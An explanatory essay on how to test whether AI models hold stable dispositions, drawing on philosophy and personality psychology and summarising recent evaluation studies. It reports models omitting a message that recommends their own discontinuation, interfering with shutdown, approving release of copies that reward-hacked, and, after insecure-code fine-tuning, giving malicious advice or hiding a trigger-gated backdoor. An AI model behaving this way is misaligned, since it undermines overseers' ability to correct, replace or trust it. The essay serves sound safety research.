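A glass is fragile even if nobody ever knocks it over, because fragility concerns what the glass would do if someone did. *Dispositions*, a 2006 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the simple definition that an object is disposed to do *M* in condition *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* occurred.

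Everyday words for dispositions are vague about both the behaviour and what triggers it. It is unclear whether a house of cards that collapses counts as fragile, or whether twisting an object tests its fragility as well as striking it does. Philosophers therefore often translate these words into explicit descriptions, such as "disposed to break when struck", before analysing them. The same translation helps with models. "Deceptive" might become "disposed to report a task as finished when it has failed and the user can't easily check". One tester can then build many situations that fit this description, and another can dispute whether they do. Since model outputs are partly random, the claim should also state how often the behaviour occurs.

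The simple definition has well-known counterexamples, and each has a counterpart in testing:

- A fragile glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck. The packing masks the disposition without removing it. A content filter can do the same for a model that would otherwise write attack code.
- A live wire is attached to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The attempt to test the wire removes the property under test. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test presents a similar problem.
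- A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the noise and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck without being disposed to. A model that misreads its instructions and drops an important message has likewise done what a saboteur would do, without any tendency towards sabotage.

Some philosophers say the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. Others reply that a disposition depends on the object's own nature, so a packed glass and an identical unpacked one must both have it. A tester needs to say whether a claim covers the model alone or the model with its filters, but doesn't need to settle this dispute.

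### Why single acts predict poorly

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel questioned whether broad traits predict what a person will do in a particular situation. The argument that followed became known as the person-situation debate. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, Mischel wrote in 1979 that behaviour seemed substantially stable over time but only slightly consistent across different kinds of situation.

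Seymour Epstein's work of the same year supplied an influential reply. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, cites it for the point that a person's average level of shyness or aggression is easier to predict than what the person does at any one moment, because the ups and downs tend to cancel out. A standard formula from test theory shows how large the effect can be. If people's behaviour in one situation has a correlation of *r* with their behaviour in another, the expected correlation between two averages, each taken over *k* different situations, is:

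correlation between averages = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

| Situations in each average | Expected correlation if *r* is 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

So both sides of the debate could be right about the facts, because behaviour across 20 acts predicts behaviour across another 20 fairly well, even though one act is a poor predictor of the next.

A stable average is weak evidence of a disposition if it comes from only one kind of situation. A person who is quiet at the same meeting every Monday may be quiet because of the meeting. Similarly, getting 8% on two runs of a suite shows only that the model reacts consistently to those prompts. A better test splits the situations into two halves that share no templates, scores many models on each half, and checks whether the models that do badly on one half also do badly on the other.

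Epstein also warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and make a measure less reliable and less valid. Another difficulty for safety is that a single act can matter more than the average. Knowing that a model is honest in 99.9% of situations doesn't help anyone predict which situations it will lie in.

### Four explanations of one failure

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a scenario in which an AI assistant picks out the workplace messages that a chief executive needs to see. One message recommends discontinuing the assistant, and the assistant fails if it leaves that message out. Such a failure has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results when the tester changes the scenario.

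| Explanation | What should happen in other versions |
|---|---|
| A general tendency to protect itself | The assistant resists other threats too, but passes on a message about scrapping an unrelated product |
| A weakness to one wording | A light rewrite stops the omission, although the threat remains |
| Role play | The omission becomes rarer when the scenario reads less like a story about a rogue AI |
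| Misunderstanding | Clearer instructions stop the omission, and without them the assistant drops other important messages too |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Even if the model was role-playing, its behaviour could still be harmful, because a real situation may resemble the story and the model's actions would then have real effects.

A low failure rate is just as ambiguous. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than other models do. It may care less about survival, or it may be less willing to interfere with any procedure that people have set up. Both explanations predict little interference with shutdown procedures, but they predict different behaviour when the threat to the model takes another form. The researchers suggest comparing how often the model interferes when interference can change the outcome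 and when it can't. They argue that changes in a rate distinguish between explanations better than the rate itself.

### Varying twelve factors independently

Järviniemi and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale. They chose 12 features of a situation and built test environments in which they could change each one separately. They call six of them strategic, meaning that these features affect whether misbehaviour would help an agent pursuing a goal. They acknowledge that the division is a judgement call.

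| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
| Whether someone threatens to replace or restrict it | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
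| Whether the misbehaviour would achieve its aim | The date |
| Whether anyone can read its reasoning | The name of the tag around its reasoning |

The 11 environments came from six basic scenarios. In one, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI. In another, a model reviews transcripts from copies of itself and can recommend releasing the model even though the transcripts show reward hacking. A judge model looked for one specified act in each environment. The researchers call these acts "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because a model may have innocent reasons for them.

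The 628,653 samples came from 23 models run with randomly drawn combinations of factors, and 21% contained the unsanctioned act. The rate was about 5% in the environments where behaving well was easiest and 51% where it was hardest. Rates for individual models varied even more between environments. GPT-5 failed in 9% of its samples overall, but all 678 failures came from one environment, where it didn't flag an incorrect automated decision in a review. It had no failures in 5,309 attempts across the other ten.

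To separate the factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, an equation that turns a sum of effects into a probability:

chance of the unsanctioned act = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)))

Here *b* is the starting level for a given model and environment, and each *c* is the effect of one factor's current setting. The effects multiply the odds of the act. Suppose a model's starting odds are 1 to 19, a rate of 5%. If a goal conflict doubles the odds, they become 2 to 19, or 9.5%. If an instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour then halves them, the rate returns to 5%. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so the researchers can compare effects on models that rarely misbehave with effects on models that often do.

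They then asked how much of the behaviour each group of factors explained. They fitted the equation with strategic factors only, with non-strategic factors only, and with both, and measured how far each version improved on one with no factors:

strategic share = (gain from strategic only − gain from non-strategic only + gain from both) / (2 × gain from both)

Suppose the gain is 60 with the strategic factors alone, 50 with the other factors alone, and 100 with both. The strategic factors then add 60 when they enter the equation first and 100 − 50, or 50, when they enter last. Their share of the total gain is based on the average of these two amounts, which gives (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55%. Averaging splits any overlap between the two sets of factors equally.

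### What the factors explained

For the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the explained behaviour on average, and the share was between 30% and 70% for most models. It had no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether half is high or low.

In a few combinations of model and environment, the researchers sampled the same situations 30 times to find out how much of the behaviour any equation could predict. An equation with extra factors specific to each environment captured roughly half of this predictable part on average, and the 12 standard factors alone often captured much less.

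The strongest evidence for a general tendency concerns goals. Giving a model a goal, or setting its goal against people's goals, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment. A quirk of one prompt would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern across models and environments. Minor rewording of the user's instructions made practically no difference, which suggests that the behaviour in these environments doesn't depend on one wording.

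Even this result has an innocent explanation in some cases. The effect of goal conflict was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models, and largest in a scenario where a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models often asked the user to clarify before sending anything. The judge counted this as a failure to carry out a time-sensitive request, although a cautious human assistant might have done the same.

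The researchers repeated the analysis without the four environments whose failures were most open to dispute. The effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models, and strategic factors explained less of those models' behaviour. One of the excluded environments was the transcript review, where many models had not read all the transcripts. Llama 3.3 70B recommended release in 7,107 of 7,118 attempts there, but it would be rash to treat that as evidence that it protects its copies.

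Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference to what the models did. This should matter a great deal to an agent that chooses actions for their consequences, so Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story. But they don't know whether the models detected that an action would be pointless. The cues were often subtle, such as a calendar entry for a later meeting, while the threats and goal conflicts could fill several paragraphs.

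### Tuning a scenario until it misfires

In the first versions of these environments, the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. They had to change the environments until some appeared, which they believe is common in misalignment research. This is acceptable when the aim is to prove that a safeguard can fail, but using the same environments to explain why the model failed is a mistake known as circular analysis.

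If a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario until a model misbehaves, removing any part of the final version is likely to reduce the misbehaviour somewhat. This is regression to the mean. The scenario is an extreme case, chosen because it produced failures, and similar scenarios usually produce less extreme results. Suppose the scenario threatens to shut the model down, and the model misbehaves less once the researcher removes the threat. That decline alone does not show that the model wants to survive, because removing something else might also have reduced the misbehaviour.

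Chance alone can produce the pattern. Suppose the model misbehaves 5% of the time in every version, with or without the threat, and the researcher tries 40 versions with 20 runs each. There is about a 96% chance that at least one version will show three or more failures, a rate of 15% or higher. If the researcher stops at that version and runs it again without the threat, the expected failure rate is 5%, so the threat appears to have at least tripled the rate.

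Running the chosen version again would expose that error but not solve the whole problem. The researcher tuned every other detail while the threat was present, so those details may work only in combination with it. Removing the threat would then break that combination, but removing an irrelevant detail might have broken it just as well.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each change on randomly drawn models and combinations of factors, and keeping changes that raised the average rate. The draws were uneven. Three-quarters included a goal conflict, for example, so the researchers got more feedback about changes that worked alongside one. They don't think this seriously distorted the comparison between factors. They are less sure that the results apply to ordinary situations, because they designed every environment to produce misbehaviour and some models showed signs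 of knowing they were being tested.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, criticises the field more broadly. It compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read a great deal into a few striking exchanges. As Järviniemi and colleagues summarise the criticism, studies of models' propensities have relied on anecdotes and lacked clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

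One reply is that a single reproduced case of blackmail still proves that a model can blackmail someone. The criticism applies once somebody describes the model as a blackmailer. *Propensity Inference* is a more practical reply. Järviniemi and colleagues published their questions and methods in advance, varied the conditions systematically and released their transcripts. Summerfield and Luettgau helped with the project. Even so, the researchers say that their work provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about misalignment, because they could not state in testable form what a model believes and is trying to achieve.

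### A case where varied failures had one cause

A tester usually has a finished model and can only guess at what produced its behaviour. Researchers who train the model themselves can change one thing and observe the effect. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The training data contained nothing about ethics or AI, but when asked questions unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

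The failures had little in common on the surface, so a suite that grouped prompts by topic would have spread them over several families, yet they followed one change in training. Comparison models were trained on the same kind of code, but the user in their training data asked for insecure code for a security class. These models did not show the broad misbehaviour, which suggests that the other models had learned something about the intention behind the code and carried it over to other subjects. *Teaching Claude Why* describes a similar but desirable transfer, from advice about users' dilemmas to a model's own conduct.

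The misbehaviour was considerably more frequent on a small set of questions that the researchers had selected than on a broader set that they had pre-registered (fixed before seeing any answers). The pre-registered rate is the better guide to how widely the change had spread, because the rate on the selected questions is biased upward in the same way as the rate on a suite built from successful attacks. The selected questions are still useful as illustrations.

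The retrained models also behaved normally much of the time, so the disposition was a matter of degree. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Those models misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present. This is a clear example of a masked disposition, because a suite of any size would probably have missed the misbehaviour unless its builder knew the trigger.

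### Whether propensity scores predict anything

If models have stable propensities, a score measured on one set of tasks should help predict behaviour on another. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a scale for such scores. More ability never hurts on a task, but it is possible to have too much or too little of a propensity. An extremely cautious model turns down good bets, and a reckless one accepts bad ones. Each task therefore has an ideal band, and the chance of success falls away on both sides of it:

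chance of success = *A* × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − lower limit)) × *σ*(*a*(upper limit − *θ*))

In this formula, *θ* is the model's propensity, *σ* is the S-shaped logistic curve used in item response theory, *a* sets how sharply the chance falls at the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. For example, a model that prefers red things might have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly, so the band is wider.

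The researchers wrote about 250 simple questions for each of four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. They instructed models to be more or less biased, in seven steps. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured score had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed level. This is good evidence that the scale measures something. It also means that one paragraph of instructions can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, so a score describes the model together with its instructions.

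They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One version received labels for the abilities each question demands, and another also received labels for the propensities involved. They tested both on six established benchmarks, none of them designed to measure propensities. When the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmark, the propensity labels raised its AUC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38). When the whole benchmark was new, the labels raised it by 0.019 (*p* = 0.0068), and the prediction improved for 10 of the 12 models.

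The improvement is small, but it appears on unfamiliar material, where a disposition ought to be most useful. However, the extra labels describe the questions rather than the models, so the result shows that knowing whether a question calls for caution or confidence helps predict success on it. It is weaker evidence that a model's measured caution carries over from the researchers' own questions to a new benchmark.

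In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including altruism and the need for power, with questions set in ten contexts for each. So far they have checked only the questions, not the models. A language model that independently rated the questions matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

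### Whether the profile comes from the questionnaire

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) reach a much more sceptical conclusion about tests borrowed from human psychology. They gave 56 models a personality questionnaire and a set of risk-taking tests, and compared the answers with those of large groups of people.

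Their method depends on pairs of statements that point in opposite directions. A worrier should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Somebody who agrees with both is probably showing a preference for one end of the scale. For each person or model, the researchers calculated:

trait = midpoint + (average on forward items − average on reversed items) / 2

response bias = (average on forward items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

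On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both forward and reverse-scored items has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a response bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, the same model would have scored 4 and looked anxious.

Among people, high scores on forward items went with low scores on reversed items, as they should, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits. Among models, the correlations ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with the opposite kind too. The researchers estimated that response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

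The usual check on a questionnaire would have missed this problem, because researchers often take high agreement between items as a sign that a test measures one coherent trait. Across 29 tests, the models' answers agreed strongly when nearly all the items pointed the same way and hardly at all when the directions were balanced (the correlation between balance and agreement was −0.95). The same problem affected choices between lotteries, where a model may prefer whichever option is labelled B.

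The bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open-weight ones, but still more than twice that of the average person. It was also fairly stable within each model, so the models did have a consistent tendency, though not the one named in the test's title. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, since tests made for humans, with items about enjoying parties, may suit models badly.

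Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried a more suitable test in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with two opposing courses of action, and recorded which course each of 25 models recommended. The models' self-descriptions predicted their advice poorly. Many models endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive choice.

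Even on dilemmas that divided human volunteers equally, a model's 20 answers to the same request for advice agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. This is Mischel's pattern again, in which behaviour is stable in a given situation but does not necessarily match a general trait.

These results count against questionnaire-based profiles more than against propensities inferred from models' behaviour. But a red-team suite has the same design fault as an unbalanced questionnaire if refusal is the right response to every prompt. The equivalent of a reversed item is a harmless request disguised in the same way as an attack. Suppose two models each refuse 92% of the attacks in a suite, but one also refuses 85% of the harmless versions and the other refuses 5%. Only the second model's results give much reason to think that it is responding to the harm.
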